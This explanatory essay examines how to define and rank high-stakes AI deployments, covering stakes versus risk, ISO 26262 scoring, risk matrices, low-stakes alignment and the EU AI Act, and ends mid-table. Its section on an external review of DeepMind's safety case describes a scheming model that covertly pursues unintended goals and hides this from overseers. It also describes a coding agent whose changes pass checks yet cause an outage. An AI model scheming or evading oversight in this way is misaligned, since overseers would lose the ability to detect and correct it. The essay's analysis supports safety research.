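# High-Stakes AI Deployments: What Counts as One and How Safety Research Should Choose Which to Study

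## What "stakes" and "deployment context" mean

A high-stakes AI deployment is a use of an AI system in which a failure could do serious harm, such as death or injury, loss of liberty, or the breakdown of a service on which many people depend. Regulators use the phrase, or similar terms such as "high-risk" and "critical", to decide which systems need extra checks. Companies use it to decide where a person must approve what a system does. Safety researchers can study only a few of the ways people use AI, and they use the phrase to justify their choice. These groups share no definition, partly because they apply one word to several different things.

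As a running example, suppose a hospital uses a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The model transcribes recorded consultations into draft notes for the medical record, ranks waiting patients by urgency, and proposes doses of medicine, which a doctor accepts or changes.

### Stakes and risk

Stakes are how much can be lost if a system fails or misbehaves in a given use, however likely that is. Risk combines stakes with that likelihood. A well-tested autopilot is high-stakes because a failure at the wrong moment can kill everyone aboard, but low-risk because such failures are rare. A film recommender fails often but is low-stakes, because a bad recommendation wastes about ten minutes of the viewer's time.

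In its simplest form, risk is probability multiplied by loss, so different combinations of the two can produce the same risk. A fault that occurs once in a million uses and costs a million dollars has the same expected cost per use as a fault that occurs every time and costs one dollar. The operator learns about the one-dollar fault on the first day but may run the system for years without any sign of the million-dollar one.

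Researchers choosing what to study have another reason to separate stakes from the likelihood of failure. A safety study usually tries to measure that likelihood, which changes with every new model. The stakes depend mostly on where the system is used and what people do with its output, so researchers can estimate them before running any tests.

Clinical transcription shows the difference between stakes and deployment context. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in the clinics of University of California, Davis Health in mid-2024. Thirty-one physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from recorded conversation. They checked 356 of the drafts and measured the stakes of each error by scoring the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. Nineteen of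 the checked drafts (5.3%) contained an error scored 4 or 5. One gave the wrong dose in the treatment plan, and another wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

The risk to patients is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many of these errors survived the physicians' review. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, 14.9% were not edited at all. That is worrying but ambiguous, since a physician may have read an unedited note closely and found nothing wrong. The 5.3% figure is also rough, because volunteers graded drafts of their own visits by their own judgment, and the tool is now more than two years old. But even a low error rate can matter. *Beyond human ears*, a review of AI scribes, cites studies that put the rate of fabricated content at around 1–3% and warns that even this small share can have profound implications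 for patient safety.

### What the label attaches to

People use "high-stakes" to describe a sector, a use within a sector, a system, or a single action. Which of the hospital's three jobs count as high-stakes changes with each usage.

| Label attached to | Transcribing notes | Ranking patients | Proposing doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | High, as healthcare | High, as healthcare | High, as healthcare |
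| Use | Low at first sight | High | High |
| System | Same as the other two, since the model is the same | Same | Same |
| Single action | Low for most lines, high for the line that records a dose | High when a very sick patient drops down the list | High for insulin, low for a mild skin cream |

The case for labelling whole sectors as high-stakes is that individual uses are difficult to judge. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give the example of a police incident report summary, which looks like a clerical convenience until a supervisor relies on it alone to decide whether to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person. They argue that the stakes belong to the organisation through which an output circulates and are not a fixed property of the tool. They add that many small uses may together change what a police force knows and decides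 more than any single conspicuous use does. Sorting uses into high and low stakes can therefore give "false comfort", and they suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes.

Their point about circulation is strong and applies directly to hospital notes. But labeling every use in a sector high-stakes is too broad a remedy, because the label then no longer helps anyone decide which use to examine first. Tracing where each use's output goes, and who acts on it, would address the same worry without labeling the whole sector.

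Labels on systems have a different weakness: they often ignore how a system is used. RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation, defines such systems by both how the model is used and what it can do. Many policy approaches consider only capability, which they estimate from the computing power behind the model. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the incidents it describes involve single-purpose systems, which a threshold on general capability would miss. Such a threshold would also treat the hospital's model the same whether it formatted a letter or set a dose.

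At the level of actions, "stakes" has a technical sense that can mislead outsiders. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) and calls a context low-stakes if it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. Developers then have a chance to notice the early ones and correct the system by further training. A single wrong insulin dose can kill, so dosing is high-stakes in this sense too. Ranking patients is less clear, because a model that slightly underrates one group might do unacceptable harm only after thousands of decisions. That would make it low-stakes however many people it eventually hurt. The paper accepts that some highly consequential deployments might plausibly count as low-stakes.

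### Setting and use together

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a deployment context as the combination of a system's environment and its intended use, and applies the label "high-stakes" to that combination. In its example, an AI system that scans and transcribes archival documents and one that forms part of an active targeting system both work in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes deployment context.

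They propose that high-stakes contexts share two characteristics. First, one can reasonably expect malfunctions there to have severe impacts. Second, the context has features, such as high complexity and limited time to respond, that make a malfunction more likely to escalate into rapid and unavoidable failures elsewhere. For this they cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some technologies are so intricate and tightly linked that serious accidents are a normal product of running them. "Malfunction" here covers both ordinary faults and misalignment, in which a system's goals, and so its behaviour, depart from what people intended.

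Stix and colleagues note that malfunctions are not necessarily more likely in high-stakes contexts, so theirs is a definition of stakes. They also introduce it as a way to pick out contexts with a higher *risk* of loss of control. The two statements are compatible because a fault may be no more likely in a power grid than in an archive, but far more likely to grow into something nobody can contain.

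The definition was written for loss of control, which limits its use for other kinds of harm. Loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, and regaining it is very costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues exclude smaller events, which they call "deviations", using a threshold from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a United States government exercise that identifies threats of national significance. An AI system that deleted an entire database against instructions falls below this threshold, and a death on a hospital ward presumably would too.

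The account holds that environment and use both matter, but its examples, drawn largely from published scenarios, are all environments: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. It also leaves open which metrics should decide whether a context is high-stakes. Its list treats AI research as high-stakes, whereas *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives it as a possible low-stakes deployment, provided that early advanced systems do safety research under sufficiently careful conditions. This disagreement is mostly verbal, because the list reflects how much could go wrong in the end, while the safety case depends on how much could go wrong in one step.

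### Affordances and permissions

Two hospitals could use the same model for the same job and still face different stakes if one has connected it to more things. Stix and colleagues define an affordance as a resource or opportunity through which a system can affect the world. Access to email infrastructure lets a system communicate with outsiders. The ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials lets it allocate computing resources to itself or expand its own privileges. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. For example, a system with technical access to a social media site may be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Permission to publish has no effect if the system cannot reach the site.

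The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts much of this scheme but changes some of the terms. It calls the combination of use and surroundings a "deployment environment" and identifies criticality, access and permissions as the features that matter most for loss of control. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or financial systems. Access is roughly what Stix and colleagues mean by affordances.

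In the hospital, the dosing model might show a number on a screen, write an order into the pharmacy system, or control an infusion pump. Each successive option adds an affordance and leaves people fewer chances to object. The usual advice is to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, points out that an organisation may also authorise less than its technology would support.

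However, withholding permissions protects people less than it seems to. *AI-GRACE* also notes that recommendations can have significant effects even when the system executes nothing. If a doctor accepts a proposed dose at a glance, the patient receives the same injection as if the model had controlled the pump. The protection depends on how carefully someone checks the dose, which a list of system settings does not show.

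### Fatal errors that do not cascade

An American malpractice case that involved no AI tests the cascade condition. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, by Rubin, Russell and Cohn, describes a 59-year-old woman whose physician dictated a discharge summary prescribing 8 units of insulin. The hospital sent its dictation to an American transcription company, which passed the work to subcontractors in India, where someone typed 80 instead of 8. Because the original forms were away for scanning, a nurse copied the dose from the typed summary, which the physician had neither reviewed nor signed, onto an admission order that carried the physician's signature. Staff at a rehabilitation facility followed the order. The woman went into cardiopulmonary arrest and died eight days later. A jury awarded her family $140 million, which the hospital called excessive, according to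 AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012).

The harm was as severe as it can be for one person. But the error affected no one else, even though several people handled it, and it was avoidable. Rubin and colleagues remark that a quick look at a drug reference might have prompted the nurse to call a physician or pharmacist. A strict reading of the cascade condition excludes this failure.

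The condition could be read as applying to the features of a context rather than the course of one accident. Medical transcription might then qualify, because hospitals are complex and often short of time, even though this particular error did not spread. But a chatbot that advises one diabetic at home on how much insulin to take could give an equally deadly wrong answer and still not qualify, because it is not part of a complex organisation and there may be no hurry.

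Requiring that a failure be able to cascade makes sense for loss of control, since a failure that cannot spread is unlikely to escape containment. But the requirement excludes too much as a general test of stakes. In other cases, a tendency to cascade is better treated as a factor that raises the stakes. How it combines with severity and the other criteria is a separate problem.

Software errors are also harder to call isolated, because a model may repeat a mistake wherever the same input recurs, whereas a typist's error on one prescription tells us little about the next. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories, and the scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, about 2%. Eight of the errors were in the names of medicines, and three of those eight misidentified the same drug, lercanidipine. Such errors don't trigger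 one another, but the number of patients affected can grow with every clinic that installs the tool.

Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of one clinic's experience, describes a scribe that turned the drug name pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, which any cardiologist would question before signing. Others are harder to catch because they look like ordinary record entries. In the simulated histories, a strength of 145 mg became 160 mg, and another entry listed 80 units of insulin.

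### What a wrong label costs

The high-stakes label matters because many governance frameworks call for extra scrutiny in high-stakes contexts, or for keeping general-purpose AI out of them entirely, as Relins and Birks observe. If a regulator fails to label a dangerous use, it stays under ordinary rules, and people may get hurt before anyone reviews it again. Labeling too many uses means giving up benefits, a trade-off that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for critical environments generally. In the cardiology clinic, the scribe that invented plant care also cut documentation time by about 30% per outpatient visit in a first evaluation. A ban on AI in healthcare would prevent the scribe's errors but also lose that time saving.

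Deployers bear the consequences of misjudging stakes more directly. According to testimony in the insulin case, outsourcing transcription saved two cents per line of text. The hospital had treated typing as clerical work and chosen a provider on price, and nobody checked the output as if a life depended on it. But careful checking can take as long as the work itself. Relins and Birks argue that verifying a fluent, extended analysis often means doing the analysis again, so a hospital that required full verification of every draft note might find that its physicians could have written the notes themselves in the same time.

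When researchers mislabel the stakes of a deployment, they usually end up studying the wrong thing. If they label by sector, a test of archive scanning counts as research on high-stakes military AI, and a good result may reassure people who are building targeting systems. If they label by use and "transcribing notes" sounds harmless, nobody builds the test that would catch an 8 transcribed as an 80.

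## How severity, reversibility, exposure and controllability combine

Most methods for judging the stakes of a deployment assess it on a few criteria, usually severity, reversibility, exposure and controllability, and then combine the results. A change in any one of these can change the stakes even if the others stay the same.

### The criteria one at a time

Severity is how bad the harm is for those it reaches. Suppose the hospital's dosing model doubles the dose for two patients on different drugs. One patient is drowsy for a day, and the other spends the day in intensive care. Both recover fully, and nobody could have caught either mistake sooner, so the errors differ only in severity.

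Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo a harm. If an AI system mistakenly deletes a week of a hospital's scans, the hospital can restore them overnight if it has a backup. Without one, it can't replace scans of tumours that surgeons have since removed. Speed matters too, because a welfare office that wrongly stops a payment can refund all of it a year later, but by then the claimant may have lost their home.

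Exposure is how many people or systems a failure can reach, and how often. If an AI medical scribe drops the word "not" from one note in a thousand, it will affect about five hundred times as many patients when five hundred similar clinics use it as when one does, but the harm to each affected patient is the same.

Controllability is the chance that someone notices a failure and stops the harm in time. Suppose an infusion pump starts to run ten times too fast. On one ward, an alarm sounds and a nurse stops the pump within a minute. On another, staff have muted the alarm because it goes off all night. Controllability is lower on the second ward, even if the drug, the patient and the antidote are the same.

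Controllability is about whether someone can prevent a harm, and reversibility is about whether the harm can be undone afterward. They are easy to confuse because both reduce the final damage. A deleted archive with a good backup can be restored even if nobody could have stopped the deletion, while a fatal overdose can't be undone even if an attentive nurse would usually prevent it.

Controllability is also a probability, but it can be part of a measure of stakes because stakes leave out only the likelihood of the failure itself. Once we assume the failure, its consequences still depend partly on chance, and controllability describes that part.

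The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, which the American policy organisation SCSP wrote with a Johns Hopkins laboratory, divides the subject differently. It puts "lack of detectability" under likelihood and splits severity into scale, scope, duration and disproportionality, meaning whether one group bears more of the harm than others. It also includes whether people can opt out. Pedestrians, for example, share the street with driverless cars without having chosen to, unlike the cars' passengers. Disproportionality and the ability to opt out can both matter, but neither fits neatly under the four criteria.

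### Coupling and complexity

A failure can also do damage well beyond the system's users. Perrow, whom Stix and colleagues cite, gave the standard account of how this happens in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted technologies by their coupling and complexity.

Coupling is tight when parts of a system depend on each other so closely that one failure spreads before anyone can act. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. When coupling is loose, people have time to pause, improvise or make substitutions. Complexity is the degree to which parts interact in ways that operators did not expect and cannot see at the time.

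A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because everyone understands what happens downstream if it breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to another. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, small faults eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw, and too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening, which is why Perrow called their accidents normal. He placed each technology on these two dimensions by his own judgement and acknowledged that there was no reliable way to measure them.

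*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recounts two software failures that illustrate tight coupling. Either fault would have been an ordinary bug on a single test machine. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

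Coupling probably does not need its own score, because it increases exposure, since a failure reaches more people, and reduces controllability, since there is less time to stop it. If an assessor has already counted the businesses that depend on a computer network and the minutes available to save them, adding points for coupling would count the same facts twice. But people often count only a system's direct users, so asking about coupling is still a useful check.

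Unconnected AI systems can also fail together, because many organisations use the same model. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) warns of correlated failures across several high-stakes domains at once. A hospital and a bank that use the same model may share its weaknesses, although neither depends on the other. This is best treated as exposure rather than as coupling in Perrow's sense.

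### The road-vehicle standard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list hazardous events, such as a car steering itself out of its lane on a motorway, and give each event a class for severity, exposure and controllability.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
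| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely situation | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers would avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% would avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1–10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% would avoid harm |
| 4 | (none) | Over 10% of operating time | (none) |

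The classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest, and sets how rigorously engineers must design and test the relevant parts. The standard presents the levels in a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same results. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7, and no level is required if any criterion is rated zero.

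A lane-centring system steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has used the standard's concept phase to derive safety requirements for a generic system. If the system suddenly steered hard to one side at motorway speed, the crash could kill someone (S3). Motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of operating time (E4), and most drivers could not recover (C3). The total is 10, so the level is D.

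Now suppose the designers limit the steering force so that at least 90% of drivers can hold the car in its lane. Controllability changes from C3 to C2, the total falls to 9, and the level drops to C, even though the fault is as likely as before and a crash would be just as deadly. If the limit were low enough for 99% of drivers to stay in the lane, the level would drop to B.

Each step up in the upper exposure classes or the controllability classes represents roughly a tenfold increase in probability, so adding the class numbers roughly multiplies the probabilities. Severity has no comparable unit, so including it in the sum involves a value judgement that is easy to miss. For example, an uncontrollable fault that can kill, in a situation that takes up 5% of operating time, gets the same level as an uncontrollable fault that causes severe but survivable injuries in a situation that takes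 up 20%.

The method separates stakes from risk, much as safety researchers need to. Engineers assign the level before they know how often the part will fail, then use that level to decide how reliable the part has to be. The method also doesn't require a cascade, so a steering fault that kills one driver can reach level D, although Stix and colleagues' definition of a high-stakes context would exclude it.

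Still, the standard does not transfer directly to other fields. "Exposure" here means the share of time a vehicle spends in a dangerous situation, regardless of how many vehicles are on the road. The top severity class includes both a crash that kills one person and one that kills fifty. Reversibility appears only indirectly, through the permanence of death and some injuries. These choices make sense when every hazard is a road accident, but they give no way to compare the risks of a car with those of a power grid.

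### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the same three factors to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). They were reviewing a safety case in which DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind had published no analysis of how critical the deployment was, so the six reviewers, who had little contact with the company, did their own.

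The reviewers rated severity as high because the safety case was about severe harm. DeepMind had not defined that term, so the reviewers took it to mean a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". If the phrase covered all of Google, the model might work on products with billions of users, such as Chrome and Android. If it covered only DeepMind, far fewer people would use the model, but they would use it to develop frontier AI. The reviewers considered exposure substantial in both cases.

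The reviewers called controllability uncertain. A scheming model would hide what it was doing, and the people overseeing it may tire, trust its output too readily or receive more of it than they can check. The reviewers concluded that the combination "points toward a high-criticality classification" and that a comparable profile in cars or aircraft would trigger the strictest assurance requirements.

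The conclusion is reasonable, but the reviewers reached it by judgement, without assigning classes or computing an ASIL. If we assign S3 and E4, the ASIL is D when the model is hard to control and B even when it is easy to control. Doubts about controllability therefore affect how strict the requirements should be, but not whether there should be any.

The severity rating is less well supported, because the reviewers based it largely on the subject of the document, whereas a car engineer rates the severity of a particular event. By the reviewers' reasoning, any safety case about catastrophic harm would get the top rating, even if the model had only a low-stakes task such as sorting office mail.

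Their work on how harm could happen is more convincing. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live operation. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass and a colleague approves the change. Under normal load, the new settings trigger an outage of Google's cloud service, which payment processors, airlines and hospitals rely on. The reviewers judged this moderately plausible without extra safeguards, and it could happen without the model scheming. An account like this supports a high severity rating because it identifies what would fail and who would suffer.

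### Two uses with equal expected harm

Any way of combining the criteria has to weigh the size of a harm against its frequency. An AI system that makes a million small decisions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one injury, causes 100 injuries a year on average. So does a system that makes a single decision a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000 injuries.

There is a good case for treating the stakes of two deployments as equal if they have the same expected number of injuries, even if one causes them steadily and the other in a rare disaster. An injury is just as bad for the person who suffers it whether it happens alone or alongside 99,999 others. A government that oversaw a thousand deployments of each kind would expect the same total from both. If it spent more on preventing the rare disaster than on preventing the steady injuries, more people would be injured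 for the same money. Dramatic events already attract plenty of attention, and comparing deployments by expected harm helps correct for that.

The case against starts from the definition of stakes, which excludes the chance of failure. One decision can cause one injury in the first system and 100,000 in the second. The consequences may also grow faster than the number of injuries. Hospitals can treat 100 extra patients over a year, but 100,000 in a day would overwhelm them, and some people would die who could otherwise have been saved. In principle, an estimate could account for this by counting the disaster as more than 100,000 injuries, but few people who estimate harm make that correction.

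Regulators often treat the two kinds of harm differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that official limits on deaths are more commonly set as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single expected value. Such a limit can be a curve on a graph, showing how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen. The two systems would sit at different points on that graph, so a regulator could accept one and reject the other.

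The strongest reason to treat the two systems differently, at least for research, is that we can check only one of the two probabilities. The first system causes about 100 injuries a year. If they are independent, the count will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years, so a sudden doubling would be obvious. The second system has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster if its estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is right, and a 90% chance if the true risk is ten times higher. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very little evidence about which figure is correct.

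The two uses have equal expected harm, but on balance the single large decision has higher stakes. The case for researching it before deployment is stronger, because operators would not discover a mistake in the estimate until it was too late. But this assumes that the small failures are independent. If one flaw in the model affected every decision, the first system could injure a million people in a year, ten times as many as the second.

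### Low stakes and learning from mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the ability to learn from mistakes part of his definition of low stakes. In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses the term similarly.

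Developers of a low-stakes system do not have to anticipate every difficult case, because they can train it on the cases that come up. Even when the world changes, the mistakes the system makes before the next round of training do little harm. In a high-stakes situation, the system must get some decisions right without having failed at them first.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is that the system's total loss, compared with that of a system that behaves as intended, grows no faster than ρk√T. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions should produce only about twice the loss, so the loss per decision shrinks over time. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the most damage the system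 can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

For the system above that makes a single large decision, ρ is 100,000 injuries, and retraining afterwards does not help those already injured. For the system that makes a million small decisions, ρ is one injury and k depends on how quickly the developers respond. If they retrain every day, k is about 2,700, so even if every decision went wrong, at most about 2,700 people could be injured before the correction. If they retrain every month, the figure rises to about 83,000, close to the 100,000 injuries from the single decision. A deployment can therefore become higher-stakes because its developers take longer to fix it.

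The argument also depends on good feedback. Christiano's derivation starts by assuming that developers can measure exactly how good each decision was, though he accepts that in reality this may take years. In the hospital, retraining would not correct a dosing error that nobody had recognised, however small each decision was. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simpler class of problems than training neural networks, and Christiano extends it to neural networks by informal argument.

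Christiano chose the low-stakes case because it isolates one part of the alignment problem, giving a system a good objective. He thinks things could still go badly wrong in this case through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. His definition therefore cannot be the only test of which deployments deserve study.

### When scoring grids rank hazards wrongly

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

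In a simple example, severity and frequency are each scored from 0 to 1, a score above 0.5 counts as high, and risk is the product of the two scores. A hazard is rated high if both scores are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| B | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Hazard B is the larger risk but gets the lower rating. Severity and frequency add up to 0.75 for both hazards, and if that holds for every hazard on the list, each one rated medium is a smaller risk than each one rated low. The ratings would then rank the hazards less accurately than a coin toss. This problem arises when worse harms are also rarer, which is common in practice because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

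Ranking threats by low, medium and high labels can still give the wrong order when a third factor is added. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives an example with three factors scored from 1 to 6, where 1–2 is low, 3–4 medium and 5–6 high. A threat that scores 3, 3 and 6 gets two mediums and a high, so it ranks above one that scores 4, 4 and 4 and gets three mediums. But if the factors multiply, the first threat comes to 54 and the second to 64. If they add, both come to 12. The right order depends on how the factors interact, which the labels don't show.

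SCSP's framework has a related problem. SCSP warns that a score of 4 does not mean exactly twice as much as a score of 2, but it also suggests averaging the scores and checking whether their total exceeds a threshold. Averages and totals make sense only if equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in what is being scored.

Defenders of coarse grids reply that the grids are good enough for triage, meaning separating the worst hazards from the trivial ones. Cox's own mathematics partly supports this. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a grid can guarantee that every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one, but only if it has at least three categories and no top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell.

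Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the objection on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer (correlation −0.81). Even so, the matrix ranked the real infections sensibly, and it made the kind of error Cox described only after the researchers generated extra data points. But it was crude, since its "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

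Their data also suggest that multiplying frequency by severity is not a perfect standard either. The researchers rated Epstein-Barr virus low in severity, but 90% of donors carried it, so its risk comes out at 90. HIV comes out at 0.1 because only one donor in a million carried it, even though they rated it very high in severity. This makes Epstein-Barr 900 times the greater risk, a ratio that depends on the researchers' decision to count HIV as a thousand times more severe. The product may be a fair guide to the remaining risk once blood banks screen for HIV, but it would be a very poor guide to what happens if the screening fails.

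The same problem affects a grid that satisfies all of Cox's conditions. Only one three-by-three grid does, and it rates everything in the lowest likelihood row as low risk, however severe. The decision with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring 100,000 people would fall in that row. A risk manager may accept that rating, but a researcher looking for high-stakes deployments would have discarded one of the best candidates. It is safer to sort by stakes first and consider the likelihood of failure later.

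Precise numbers are often not available for AI. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that ranking harms by severity is more honest than inventing exact scores. But people disagree about rankings too. The paper cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often rate the severity of the same incident differently. Rozell prefers a very simple numerical estimate or open expert judgement, since a grid can make subjective opinions look objective. A coarse grid seems acceptable for cutting a list of two hundred deployments to twenty, but researchers need to argue about the individual cases to choose among those twenty.

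### Where a threshold can come from

People who rank deployments to choose which to study still have to decide where "high" begins. They can use a threshold set in law or take one from a national risk assessment, a limit on tolerable risk or expert judgement.

Stix and colleagues took their threshold for loss of control from an American national risk assessment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drew partly on a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, on which severe harm means 101–1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in losses from a single incident. These thresholds suit the idea of stakes because they describe the size of a harm, not its probability. But they are designed for whole countries, so a single fatal dose in a hospital would fall far short of severe harm on the British scale too.

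Limits on tolerable risk can apply to a single death, but they also specify how likely that death may be. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

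These limits measure risk, so they cannot show directly whether a use is high-stakes. But if society demands a failure rate of one per billion hours, it must regard the failure as extremely serious. The rate also determines how much evidence a safety claim needs. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to complete a billion hours, so nobody can establish such a rate just by waiting to see what happens. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine whether a company should release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set limits on what models can do.

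That leaves a large role for expert judgement. SCSP leaves the thresholds to regulators who know each sector. In an earlier paper that the reviewers quote, DeepMind left it to society to decide which harms count as severe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that, without a consensus on severity, a developer has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers so that others can check the claim.

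Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should set thresholds in advance, since they have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. Researchers have a similar but weaker incentive. If they choose the threshold after scoring the candidate deployments, they can set it just low enough to include the one they already wanted to study.

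## Where laws and regulators draw the line

Regulators need a threshold that thousands of organisations can apply to their own systems, and they have three main ways to write one. They can list the uses that count as high-stakes, as the European Union does. They can describe the consequences that make a use high-stakes and leave each organisation to judge whether its system has them, as the United States does for its federal agencies. Or they can require a scored questionnaire and attach stricter duties to higher scores, as Canada does for its federal departments. Each method borrows from the others, but the same hospital software can still fall under strict rules in one country and ordinary ones in another.

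### The European product route

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its "high-risk" category depends more on stakes than on risk, because a company does not have to estimate how often its system will fail before classifying it. A system can enter the category in two ways under Article 6, one for products and one for named uses.

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product's safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property.

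The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the failure test with household heating. An AI system that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its worst failure is a cold house or a higher bill. Classification under the European list therefore depends partly on the consequences of failure.

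Legislators amended this part of the Act in July 2026 because they feared that the old definition was too unclear and would cover more systems than the risk justified, according to the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A system used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer qualifies as a safety component. But the next clause, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), brings many of these systems back in, because any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies.

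The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), tells businesses that the change may justify treating some systems as not high-risk. That may be true in doubtful cases, but the gas appliance's classification does not change. The effect on property damage is less clear, because the definition still mentions it but the clause that restores the failure test mentions only health and safety.

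### Named uses and their exceptions

The other route, in Article 6(2), is a list of uses. Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count, and the list is closed, so an unlisted use does not qualify even if it closely resembles a listed one. Healthcare is not a separate area. Essential services include some parts of it, such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance, and the Act leaves most of the rest to medical-device law.

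Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a system such as a language model as useful for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses even if the provider never names them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A hospital that turns a general model into an emergency triage tool may take on the provider's duties itself.

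Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider exempt a listed use from the high-risk category when the system does not materially influence the decision. Four kinds of task qualify, and the European Commission gives examples of what does and does not fall under each.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
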